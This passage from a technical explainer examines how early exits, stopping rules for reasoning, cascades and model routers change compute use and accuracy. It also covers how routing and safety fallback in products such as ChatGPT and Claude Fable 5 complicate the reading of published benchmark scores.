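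In practice the benefit outweighed this risk. The product rule reduced the share of CIFAR-100 pictures on which MSDNet lost a right answer at a later exit from about 30 to about 13 per cent, without retraining and with slightly better average accuracy. On ImageNet, the probability of the right label did not fall by more than 0.01 on any test picture. Jazbec and colleagues also tried keeping the most confident answer so far. That helped less on the datasets with many categories, but they recommend it when there are fewer than five. The product rule makes the early exits underconfident, so thresholds set for the original probabilities would no longer work as intended. It was also less useful for budgeted batches in preliminary tests.

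### Exits for each token of a language model

An early-exit language model can exit at a different layer for each token. CALM (2022) measures confidence by the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. LayerSkip (2024) trains a model so that its ordinary output head also works at intermediate layers.

Skipping layers in a language model causes a problem that image classifiers do not have. For each token, every layer stores intermediate results called keys and values, which the same layer reads when it processes later tokens. If a token exits after layer 15 of 40, layers 16 to 40 have no entries for it, but the model needs those entries when a later token runs through all 40 layers.

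CALM fills the gap by computing the missing keys and values from the state at the exit layer. This takes less computation than running the skipped layers, though it only approximates what they would have stored. Running them produces the exact entries but loses much of the saving. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that refilling the store can use up the whole ideal saving as the output grows, and that its experiments do not establish a speed-up for answers longer than one token.

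Published savings often leave out the time needed to compute the missing key-value cache entries. *River-LLM* (2026) reports that choosing an exit for each token could make a model 3.3 times faster on GSM8K with a 6 per cent drop in accuracy, but the calculation assumes that choosing exits and filling in missing entries take no time. A throughput estimate in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) includes the memory for the missing entries but not the time to compute them, so both figures are best read as upper limits.

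### Why fewer operations may not save time

A server usually processes requests in batches, producing one token for each request at every step. Some tokens in a batch will be ready to exit when others are not. Simple serving systems make the whole batch exit or continue together. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects accuracy, using a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B with an exit after layer 15 of 40, batches of 64 requests, and a threshold meant to let half the tokens exit.

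| | Tokens exiting on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | – | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| Early exit, one request at a time | 50.7% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
| Batch exits if all tokens are ready | 0.5% | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Batch exits if most are ready | 83.5% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Batch exits if any is ready | 100% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| DREX | 53% | 20.8% | 44.0% |

With the same threshold, the same model would score 21.6 per cent on GSM8K when tested one request at a time, but 3.2 per cent on a busy server where the whole batch follows the majority's exit decision. Forced exits also make later tokens worse, because those tokens build on the poor ones. Requiring all 64 tokens to agree protects accuracy, but the batch then almost never exits early. Even for single requests, early exits in this model skip about 31 per cent of the layer computation but lose nearly a fifth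 of the right answers on GSM8K.

Letting each token exit at its own layer preserves accuracy but may save very little time. At moderate batch sizes, a graphics processor spends most of each step reading the model's weights from memory, and it reads them once for the whole batch. On Liu and colleagues' hardware, Llama 2 70B took 25.4 milliseconds per step for 16 requests and 28.1 for 47. The processor still has to read the deeper layers' weights if even one token in the batch needs them.

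If 90 per cent of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, the average token uses 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 32.5 per cent of the full computation, and a single request runs 3.1 times faster. In a batch of 47, the chance that every token is ready to exit is 0.9⁴⁷, or 0.7 per cent. The computation still falls by two-thirds, but almost every step takes nearly as long as before because at least one token needs the remaining layers. With exits simulated at this and other rates, Llama 2 70B ran at most 7 per cent faster when only the tokens ready to exit skipped the deeper layers.

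DREX, the researchers' serving system, holds back tokens that need the deeper layers and runs those layers on all the waiting tokens together every few steps. Meanwhile, it can continue a waiting request from the exit layer's best guess, discarding the continuation if the guess is wrong. With the 90 per cent exit rate and 40 per cent of guesses correct, it served Llama 2 70B about 2.2 times faster than without early exits.

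That result used exits assigned at random, because none of the early-exit models the researchers tested exits that early that often without losing much accuracy. With real exits in three LayerSkip models, DREX made news summarisation 1.6 to 1.9 times faster. ROUGE-2, which scores the overlap of word pairs with a reference summary, changed by between −1.4 and +1.0 points. On GSM8K, early exits lowered scores by up to 33 points at some settings, almost entirely because of the models rather than the batching. Waiting also makes the output less smooth. With simulated exits on the 70B model, the longest pauses between tokens were up to 2.6 times as long as without early exits, though the average token arrived sooner.

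A fair speed test also compares early exits with speculative decoding, in which a small component drafts several tokens and the full model checks them, leaving the output essentially unchanged. On summaries, DREX gave speed-ups 9 to 63 per cent larger than those of EAGLE, a speculative decoding method, when the server was full. EAGLE gave larger speed-ups on summaries in batches of 16, and on passages from books its speed-ups were 7 to 36 per cent larger for the 13B and 70B models.

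### Stopping a reasoning trace early

In reasoning models, a stopping rule can also end the written reasoning before the model would have ended it, though every token still runs through all the layers. The rule checks the reasoning at intervals. If a check indicates that the model is ready to answer, the rule inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer.

Some rules use the model's internal state, which takes little extra computation but may not transfer to other models or tasks. Others have the model give a short provisional answer at each check, and stop when the answers agree or the model is confident. These answers also use tokens, which reduces the saving. Suppose a full trace takes 4,000 tokens and a rule stops it at 2,400 after checking every 200. If each provisional answer takes 48 tokens, the 12 checks add 576, and the saving falls from 40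 to 26 per cent. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that provisional answers to programming questions average around 600 tokens. At that length the 12 checks would add 7,200 tokens, bringing the total to 9,600, more than twice the length of the full trace.

Several methods published in 2026 report large savings. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that traces leading to right answers often reach high confidence early, while those leading to wrong ones tend to run long with erratic confidence. Their stopping rule uses these patterns to cut total tokens by 25 to 50 per cent compared with full reasoning. *ESTAR* (2026) makes reasoning two to three times shorter while keeping at least 95 per cent of the accuracy, which could still mean a loss of 4 points for a model that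 scores 80 per cent. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a small trained detector saves 500 to 900 tokens per query and often loses 1 to 5 per cent of accuracy. A detector trained without examples from the test datasets did about as well as one trained for each task.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested many existing stopping rules on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and counted each provisional answer as 48 tokens. An oracle that stopped every trace at its best point saved 39 per cent of tokens and gained 1.8 points of accuracy with the smaller model and 2.5 with the larger. The intervals for both gains start at zero, so even the oracle may have gained no accuracy. None of the 44 configurations tried on the smaller model, or the 21 on the larger, improved accuracy while saving tokens. On the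 smaller model, the rules that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points of accuracy. The study's own rule did no better, so poor setup of the competing rules is unlikely to explain the result. But both models are small, and larger ones may have more unnecessary reasoning to cut.

Nguyen and colleagues generate and store one full trace per question, then replay it for every rule, so differences between rules do not come from one rule happening to get a better trace. They count every generated token, including provisional answers, but do not measure running time. They also assume that a server can pause a trace, check it and resume without any overhead, so their token savings may overstate the time saved.

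Researchers can also use the replay to test whether reasoning models overthink. The test has to allow for chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of being right at every point, single answers taken at two points would go from right to wrong a quarter of the time by chance. Nguyen and colleagues therefore stopped traces at random points and generated eight answers at each. Accuracy sometimes fell at later points by more than their model of random variation predicted, so the extra reasoning itself probably did some harm.

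Inserting the marker does not always end the reasoning. In some tests, the model kept deriving equations or checking alternatives inside the answer, using tokens that the rule was supposed to save. Some correct answers also had weaker supporting arguments than the full trace would have given, which a test of final answers alone does not detect.

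## When does a benchmark score predict what users will get?

Harder queries lower the accuracy of any model. In a two-speed system they also change how many queries escalate, so both compute use and performance depend on the mix of queries. A benchmark score predicts what users will get only if the benchmark has the same mix as their queries, or if the evaluator can correct for the difference.

### One system, three mixes of queries

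In the earlier 1,000-query example, 80 per cent of the queries were easy. The rule escalated 6.25 per cent of the easy queries and 75 per cent of the hard ones. The table changes only the mix of easy and hard queries, with those rates and each path's accuracy on each type held fixed. The default path uses 1 unit per query, and escalation adds 10.

| | 95% easy | 80% easy | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
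| Escalation rate | 9.7% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Average cost | 1.97 | 3.00 | 8.50 |
| Default path alone | 91.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| System accuracy | 93.2% | 87.6% | 57.5% |
| Full escalation | 95.7% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| Gap recovered | 45% | 66% | 75% |

Accuracy falls by 36 points and compute more than quadruples between the first column and the last, although the models and the threshold stay the same. Sending every query straight to the strong model would use 10 units of compute, so the system saves 80 per cent on the first mix and 15 per cent on the last.

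Gap recovered also changes with the mix of queries, so it is unsafe to use it to compare two rules tested on different benchmarks. This rule recovers 6 per cent of the gap on easy queries and 75 per cent on hard ones, so its overall figure depends on how much of the possible gain comes from each type.

All of this assumes a fixed threshold. An operator with limited capacity on the large model might instead fix the escalation rate at 20 per cent. If every query were hard, each would still use 3 units on average, but accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 per cent.

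### Reweighting a benchmark by query type

An evaluator who knows the mix of users' queries can often correct for a benchmark with a different one. The evaluator sorts the benchmark's queries into types, measures the system on each type, and then classifies a random sample of users' queries to estimate each type's share. If wₜ is the share of type t among users' queries and Aₜ is the system's accuracy on that type, then

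A(users) = Σ wₜAₜ

Suppose half of a benchmark's queries are easy and half are hard. The example system would score 95.1 per cent on the easy half and 57.5 per cent on the hard half, or 76.3 per cent overall, and use an average of 5.06 units of inference budget per query. For users whose queries are 80 per cent easy, its estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 95.1 + 0.2 × 57.5 = 87.6 per cent. The same weighted sum works for the escalation rate and average budget use.

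This correction works only if the system behaves the same way within each type in the benchmark and in use, which is unlikely when the types are broad. If "mathematics" means competition problems in the benchmark but homework in the traffic, the system will escalate less and score higher on users' mathematics than on the benchmark's, and no choice of weights will fix the estimate.

The way a product handles conversations can also break the assumption. LiteLLM's router can keep a whole conversation on the model it picked for the first turn, so that the provider's cache stays useful. A one-line follow-up then goes to the strongest model if the opening question did, whereas in a benchmark of single prompts it would probably go to the cheapest.

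Reweighting also magnifies sampling error when the benchmark has few queries of a type that users often send. With only 20 hard queries, accuracy on them has a standard error of 11 points. If half of users' queries are hard, that alone adds 5.5 points of uncertainty to the overall estimate.

Operators can partly check the result without grading answers, because they can observe the escalation rate directly. Suppose the escalation rate is 20 per cent on the reweighted benchmark but 35 per cent in the log. A mix with 42 per cent hard queries would explain the difference and imply an accuracy of about 79 per cent. But the queries within each type might be harder while the mix is unchanged, so the operator would still need to grade a sample.

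### A vendor's simulation of real traffic

LiteLLM simulated its own router's costs on real conversations and compared them with the cost of sending everything to Claude Opus 5. The last column below shows the saving calculated from list prices, assuming every request used the same number of tokens. Per token, Haiku costs one-fifth as much as Opus, and Sonnet costs three-fifths as much.

| | Conversations | Sent to Haiku / Sonnet / Opus | Estimated saving | Saving with equal tokens |
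|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 12,000 | 76% / 14% / 10% | 64.9% | 66% |
| Developer chat | 2,056 | 48% / 27% / 25% | 65.4% | 49% |
| Consumer chat, code-heavy prompts | 993 | 13% / 34% / 53% | 20.0% | 24% |

The saving falls from about 65 per cent on consumer chat to 20 per cent on code-heavy prompts, mainly because the router sends over half of the code-heavy prompts to Opus. Developer chat saves far more than the share of requests sent to each model would suggest. The requests that went to cheaper models there must have used a disproportionate share of the tokens, so counting requests by type isn't enough to predict a bill.

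LiteLLM used these simulations to estimate what an operator would pay, but did not measure the quality of the answers. A router that sent everything to Haiku would show a saving of 80 per cent, however good or bad its answers were.

In the company's graded test of 220 prompts, a few expensive queries sharply reduced the overall saving. The router saved 81 per cent on school mathematics but only 21 per cent on software repair. The 20 repair tasks made up 9 per cent of the prompts but 55 per cent of the Opus bill, so including them lowered the overall saving from 63 per cent to 40. To estimate the saving for another mix of prompts, an evaluator should reweight the router's bill and the Opus bill separately and then compare them. Averaging the percentage savings for the six benchmarks would give 57 per cent here instead of the actual 40.

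### Choosing thresholds on separate data

Even with the right mix of queries, a score can be too high if the evaluator used the test questions to choose the threshold. The choice can overfit to those questions, as it did in Bouchard's wider searches. Suppose 15 settings are equally good and each has a 50 per cent chance of answering any of 139 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, the best of the 15 would score about 7 points too high on average. Settings tested on the same questions make many of the same errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it always favours the method with more settings to try.

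*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) compares its escalation rule with simpler ones on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks and four families of models. The main comparison uses the settings that scored highest on the test set, chosen from 15 for the paper's own rule and 12 for the simpler ones. The paper's rule won 49 of the 72 comparisons and lost 17. GPQA-Diamond had only 139 test questions, so the gains of 0 to 4.3 points there amount to between zero and six questions. An operator could not have known beforehand which setting would do best, so these results don't predict what either method would deliver.

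A sound test uses one set of queries to train the rule, another to choose the threshold and a third to measure the result. The set used to choose the threshold also needs the same mix of easy and hard queries that users send. In the running example, a threshold that escalates 20 per cent of a set that is 80 per cent easy would escalate 75 per cent of hard queries.

### When the rule has trained on similar questions

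Splitting one benchmark into three sets keeps the test questions out of the data used to fit the rule, but that data still contains questions of the same kind. The rule may learn, for example, which model does best on that benchmark's style of question, and users' queries may not share that style.

*LLM Router* (2026), not to be confused with Feng and colleagues' LLMRouter, measured this effect for six routers choosing among nine models. In one test, the routers trained only on the science and technology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and then chose models for 3,503 questions on humanities and social sciences. In the other, they trained without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and then chose models for 1,225 questions from that set. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the same routers trained on the full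 mixture.

| | Change on new MMLU-Pro subjects | Exam accuracy, exam in training | Exam accuracy, exam left out | Change on exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | −0.7 | 44.3% | 32.9% | −11.4 |
| GraphRouter | −5.7 | 50.0% | 32.9% | −17.1 |
| Unified Multitask | −1.3 | 42.9% | 30.9% | −12.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.4 | 29.8% | 23.4% | −6.4 |
| Matrix factorisation | −4.1 | 41.6% | 19.0% | −22.6 |
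| Per-Model Multitask | −0.4 | 39.0% | 12.8% | −26.2 |

Most routers did almost as well on a new subject in a familiar format, but all of them lost at least 6 points on an unfamiliar kind of question. Per-Model Multitask lost almost nothing in the first test and two-thirds of its right answers in the second, so success on the milder test is little evidence of success on the harsher one. When the exam was left out of training, five of the six routers could hardly predict which models would answer its questions correctly, with an average AUROC of about 0.55. SharedTrunkNet, the paper's own router, did better, at 0.64. It uses the internal state of an open model that has processed the question, while the others use a representation of the question's text.

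The two tests correspond roughly to the two used in *SeLMRoute* (2026). One leaves a single dataset out of training, and the other leaves out a whole domain, such as mathematics or code. The second is harder because related datasets no longer provide examples of the same skills. An evaluator should pick the test that matches the expected use. For example, if a company's new customers will bring new kinds of work, it learns little from a test that leaves out one dataset.

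On unfamiliar queries, a router can do worse than a single model used for every query. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested two existing routers on three benchmarks absent from their training. RouterDC averaged 44.6 per cent and GraphRouter 52.5, while always calling the largest model gave 64.5. On HpQA, a question-answering set, both routers scored below the smallest model. The paper's own router averaged 66.1 per cent. But *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that, when cost was ignored, none of the routers it evaluated beat the best single model on queries unlike those in training.

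Rules that act inside one network seem to transfer better than rules that choose between models. *Dr.LLM* (2025) adds small routers that skip, run or repeat each layer of a language model. On eight benchmarks that the routers were not trained on, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.85 points across four models. One likely reason is that most of the network stays in use after a bad decision about a layer, whereas choosing the wrong model can mean using one that lacks the necessary knowledge.

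### Guaranteed limits on error

Some methods use a calibration set, a group of queries held back for this purpose, to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The guarantees hold for any distribution of queries, provided that new queries come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Most need only a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration queries and the new query doesn't depend on their order.

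Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, applied this idea to early exits. They define risk as the extra error from exiting early compared with running the whole network. The obvious method is to pick the lowest threshold whose risk on the calibration set is within the limit ε. This can fail on new queries if the calibration set happens to be easy. For n calibration queries, the corrected rule requires

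n/(n + 1) × measured risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

when the loss on any query is at most 1. With 100 calibration images and a limit of 5 per cent, the measured risk must be no more than 4.05 per cent. Early exits may therefore add at most four errors, net of any they correct, instead of five.

This correction keeps the risk within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, so some sets can still produce a threshold whose risk is above the limit. A stricter version keeps the risk within the limit for at least 90 per cent of calibration sets. On ImageNet, with 100 calibration images and a 5 per cent limit, four image networks ran on average 61 per cent fewer layers with the first version and 46 per cent fewer with the stricter one. The measured risk, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the limit.

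Both versions also assume that average accuracy never falls from one exit to the next. Yu and colleagues' ImageNet results slightly violated this assumption, with an earlier exit up to 0.4 points more accurate than the last exit. The risk is also relative to the full network, so if the full network is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a limit of 5 per cent allows an error rate of up to 35 per cent.

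Dou and colleagues give a guaranteed upper limit on a cascade's error rate on multiple-choice questions. The small model answers each question 16 times, and the method keeps every option that came up often enough. They choose the cut-off on the calibration set so that the kept options include the right one with probability at least 1 − α. If only one option remains, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise the large model repeats the procedure. With K models, the probability of accepting a wrong answer is at most Kα, which is 20 per cent for two models and α = 10 per cent.

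On eight benchmarks with Llama models and α = 10 per cent, the kept options missed the right answer at most 13 per cent of the time. The miss rate exceeded 10 per cent on two benchmarks. Four had no misses, probably because the method kept so many options. On MMLU-Pro, the small model's typical set contained all ten options, so it could not miss the right answer, but that gives the user no assurance about the final answer.

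The compute a cascade uses can also vary widely at the same error setting. At α = 10 per cent, the small Llama model kept 95.6 per cent of the questions in a reading test and none in MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, even though Dou and colleagues recalibrated for each benchmark. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per question and the large one uses 2.7, the cascade averages 1.12 units on the reading test and 3.7 on the other two, where calling the large model directly would use less.

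### Certifying each stage of a cascade

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* limits the probability that any stage of the cascade accepts a wrong answer to a query. Each stage gets part of the overall error budget, which is measured over all queries. If a stage accepts answers to 10 of 100 queries and two are wrong, its error rate on accepted queries is 20 per cent, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the budget. Since at most one stage accepts an answer to each query, the stages' contributions add up to the total.

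For each benchmark, the researchers used separate queries for each step: 255 to construct candidate cascades, 1,000 to select one, between 318 and 384 to certify each of the three stages, and 300 for the final test. A stage with m wrong accepted answers among n certification queries passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its share of the budget. On MMLU, the first stage accepted 81 wrong answers in 318 queries, which gives 25.7 per cent against a limit of 26.3. Two more accepted wrong answers would have made the stage fail, and the operator would have had to use a fallback policy chosen in advance.

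The main results use an error budget of 45 per cent, which few operators would tolerate. Observed error rates were lower, at 16.7 per cent on MMLU, 23.7 on GSM8K and 35.0 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, so this was a weak test of the guarantee. The cascade was also a poor choice for these benchmarks, because its middle model alone cost less and was more accurate on all three, by 11 points on GSM8K.

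Certification often failed at smaller budgets. The lowest budgets that passed were 35 per cent on MMLU, 30 on GSM8K and 40 on HellaSwag. The guarantee does not cover an operator who tries several budgets and keeps the lowest that passes. When no stage accepts an answer, the cascade still returns its most confident one, but the guarantee doesn't count a mistake there towards the limit. That happened for only three of the 900 test queries. The researchers leave changes in the query distribution to future work.

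### Guaranteed limits on cost

Valkanas, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *C3PO*, limit the probability that a query costs more than a budget C*:

P(cost > C*) ≤ α

This is a less strict version of a per-query cap. In the running example, a query costs 11 units if it escalates and 1 if it does not, so with a budget of 5 units and α = 0.2, at most 20 per cent of queries can escalate.

The method learns its thresholds from one set of questions and checks their cost on another, the calibration set. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.2, a set of thresholds passes only if no more than 19 questions exceed the budget. The basic theorem applies to a single given set of thresholds, but the search checks many sets against the same calibration questions, so one may pass by luck. The analysis also treats each model's cost as fixed, which suits short answers better than reasoning of unpredictable length.

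On 16 benchmarks, a cascade of Llama models typically needed less than 20 per cent of the strongest model's cost to come within 2, 5 or 10 per cent of its accuracy. These figures are average savings. The guarantee covers only cost and does not limit wrong answers.

Valade and colleagues proved a related result for early exits under an average budget. With N calibration images, the share of images that an exit passes on differs from the intended share by at most a constant divided by √N, so using four times as many images halves the bound. Their method compensates for this error by letting slightly more images leave early, which helps explain why its measured compute stayed at or below the budget.

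### What the guarantees leave open

None of these guarantees holds after a large change in the mix of queries. Suppose the operator of the example system certifies that accuracy is within 5 points of full escalation, using a mix in which 80 per cent of queries are easy. The true shortfall on that mix is 4.0 points. If all the queries are hard, the shortfall rises to 12.5 points, and the share of queries that exceed the 5-unit budget rises from 20 to 75 per cent.

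The guarantees are also averages over everyone's queries. Even if the overall mix never changes, a customer who sends only hard queries has a shortfall of 12.5 points, while one who sends only easy queries has a shortfall of 1.9. An operator who wants to protect the first customer needs a separate calibration set for hard queries.

Recalibrating on recent traffic is easier when the method doesn't need labeled answers. Valkanas and colleagues compare each model's answer with the strongest model's, and one version of Jazbec and colleagues' method treats the full network's answer as correct. Operators can therefore calibrate both methods on users' own queries, but neither can detect mistakes that the strongest model or full network also makes.

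Online methods adjust the threshold as results come in. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) combines an online method with agent training, and reports costs up to 30 per cent lower than those of competing methods at the same target reliability. It measured the savings on question-answering benchmarks, so the result does not show how quickly the threshold would adapt to a change in live traffic.

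## What do published scores describe when the product itself chooses the model?

To correct a benchmark score for a different mix of queries, an evaluator has to know which path each query took. People testing a commercial product from outside often lack that information, and the vendor can change the escalation rule at any time. A score published under the product's name may describe one of its models or a mixture of several.

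### The router in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, several models in ChatGPT shared that name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over, so one person's queries could reach four different models in a day.

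OpenAI continuously retrained the router on signals from real use, including how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Any score for the whole system would therefore have applied only to the version of the router in use on the day of the test. A month later, the router might have sent the same prompt to the other model, even if neither model had changed.

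The system card reports separate scores for each model. HealthBench Hard consists of difficult conversations about health. SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, and OpenAI ran it without web access. The sycophancy test measures excessive agreement with the user.

| | Fast model | Reasoning model | Mini reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 25.5% | 46.2% | 40.3% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 46% | 55% | 22% |
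| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 47% | 40% | 26% |
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.052 | 0.040 | not given |

The gap between the fast model and the full reasoning model is about 21 points on HealthBench Hard but only 9 on SimpleQA. The mini reasoning model does much better than the fast model on health questions but answers fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. A user who moved between these two models could get better or worse answers, depending on the question.

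None of these results includes the router. If the router had sent a random half of the HealthBench Hard conversations to the reasoning model, the system would have averaged about 36 per cent. At other escalation rates, the average could have been almost anywhere between 25.5 and 46.2 per cent, and the published scores don't show what it was.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), gives GPT-5's score on HealthBench Hard as 46.2 per cent, which is the reasoning model's score. OpenAI notes below the results that it ran every model at high reasoning effort, which is "the upper bound of what a user might experience" in ChatGPT. The launch scores are therefore closer to the capability users can reach than to the performance the product delivers.

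Two other results in the system card come closer to what users received. In one, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The fast model gave 44 per cent fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o, its predecessor, and the reasoning model gave 78 per cent fewer than o3. The two percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other does not give the gap between the two models. Human checkers agreed with the automatic grader on 75 per cent of the claims they assessed, although OpenAI's researchers thought the grader was usually right when the two disagreed.

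In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy in a random sample of the fast model's responses was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. On a fixed set of test messages, the fast model's sycophancy score was 64 per cent lower than GPT-4o's (0.052 against 0.145). The fixed test was therefore a fairly good guide to the change on live traffic, though both results apply only to the fast model.

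### How many people used the reasoning model

Shortly after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published figures on the router's effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the use of reasoning models rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan.

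These appear to be shares of users, not of queries, and they include people who chose the reasoning model themselves, so they are not escalation rates. Suppose the 7 per cent of free users who used reasoning averaged as many queries each as other free users, and sent a fifth of them to the reasoning model. That model would then have received 1.4 per cent of free users' queries. If they had sent it every query, the fast model would still have answered 93 per cent of the total. Unless these people were much heavier users than average, the fast model's scores were a far better guide to what free users received than the scores in the launch announcement.

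Four months after launching the router, OpenAI removed it for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note of 11 December 2025, which announced that automatic switching to reasoning would end for both groups. Free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select the reasoning model manually. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

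OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder also cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and notes that sending more queries to expensive models cost OpenAI money. These explanations could all be true, and none of them implies that the reasoning model's answers were worse, so the change is weak evidence about the quality gap between the two paths.

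Removing the router probably lowered the performance free users got on hard questions. Before the router existed, fewer than 1 per cent of free users chose a reasoning model. If they returned to that habit, almost all of their queries would have stayed on the fast model, while the reasoning model's benchmark scores remained the same. But GPT-5.2 Instant was newer than the model it replaced, so the net effect on free users is unclear.

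The router also sent conversations with signs of psychological distress to models better suited to them. OpenAI justified dropping this for free users by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks. Those scores justify the change only if they hold for the distressed conversations the router used to send elsewhere, and an average over all conversations could hide a weakness there.

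### Automatic switching in ChatGPT now

In mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described a setting for turning automatic switching on or off. On 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro users worldwide. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons on those plans.

For business customers, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, and a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. For large organisations and universities, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says that ChatGPT switches automatically from Instant only in workspaces with specialised medical routing, although older models may still route some requests for safety or personal finance features.

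| Plan | Model behind Instant in late 2026 | Automatic move from Instant to more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI's pages differ) | Removed in December 2025 |
| Plus and Pro | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.2 rolling out | Retired in September 2026 |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol | Yes, with a setting to control it |
| Enterprise and Edu | GPT-6 Sol | Only with specialised medical routing |

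The uncertainty in the first row comes from two official OpenAI pages that disagree. The October release notes list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free and Go users, but the help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which also covers the later GPT-6.2, lists GPT-5.6 Luna. An evaluator who wants to reproduce what free users get cannot tell from the documentation which model that is, and cannot select either one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

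Most individual users now choose for themselves when to escalate. Plus subscribers can choose medium or high reasoning, and Pro subscribers can choose higher levels. Free and Go users can select "Think", which uses the same Luna model with more reasoning. The performance users get therefore depends on how often they change the setting, and OpenAI's help pages do not include that figure.

ChatGPT also still switches models when a user reaches a usage limit. A subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro is moved automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium reasoning. An evaluator who runs a long benchmark through that account could therefore start with one model and finish with another. Randomizing the question order would at least prevent the weaker model from getting all the questions at the end of the list.

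ChatGPT Voice still escalates automatically. Its conversational model can use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through harder questions. In text chats, GPT-6 can start answering while it is still reasoning and add findings later, so grading the first paragraph to appear measures something different from grading the complete response.

### Claude Fable 5 and switching to a weaker model

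In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has additional safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that automatic classifiers screened each prompt. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had enabled fallback to Opus 4.8.

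This system switches downward for safety reasons instead of upward for difficult questions, but its scores need the same care. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks. The strong model answers 900 of them and gets 540 right. The safeguards send the other 100 to a weaker model, which gets 50 right. An evaluator could report any of these scores:

- The blended score counts every answer, whichever model produced it: (540 + 50) / 1,000 = 59 per cent.
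- The refusal-as-failure score counts every diverted task as wrong: 540 / 1,000 = 54 per cent.
- The component score covers only the tasks that the strong model answered itself: 540 / 900 = 60 per cent.

If d is the share of tasks diverted, A_s is the strong model's accuracy on the tasks it answers and A_w is the weaker model's accuracy on the diverted tasks, then

blended score = (1 − d)A_s + dA_w

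refusal-as-failure score = (1 − d)A_s

The blended score measures the performance users get from an app that switches models automatically, provided the benchmark's mix of tasks matches the app's. The refusal-as-failure score measures the performance a developer gets without enabling fallback. The component score measures the strong model alone, but only on the tasks that the safeguards let through.

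None of the three is the strong model's score on the whole benchmark. If the strong model had answered the other 100 tasks, it would have scored between 54 per cent (all wrong) and 64 per cent (all right). Testing the unfiltered Mythos 5 could have narrowed that range, but independent evaluators could not do so because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

The evaluators of Fable 5 made different choices. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two companies that benchmark AI models, and from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with verifiable outcomes.

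| | Component score | Blended score | Refusal-as-failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | – | 64.9 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | – | 53% | – |
| Vals Index | – | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | – | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.8% | 22.0% | – |

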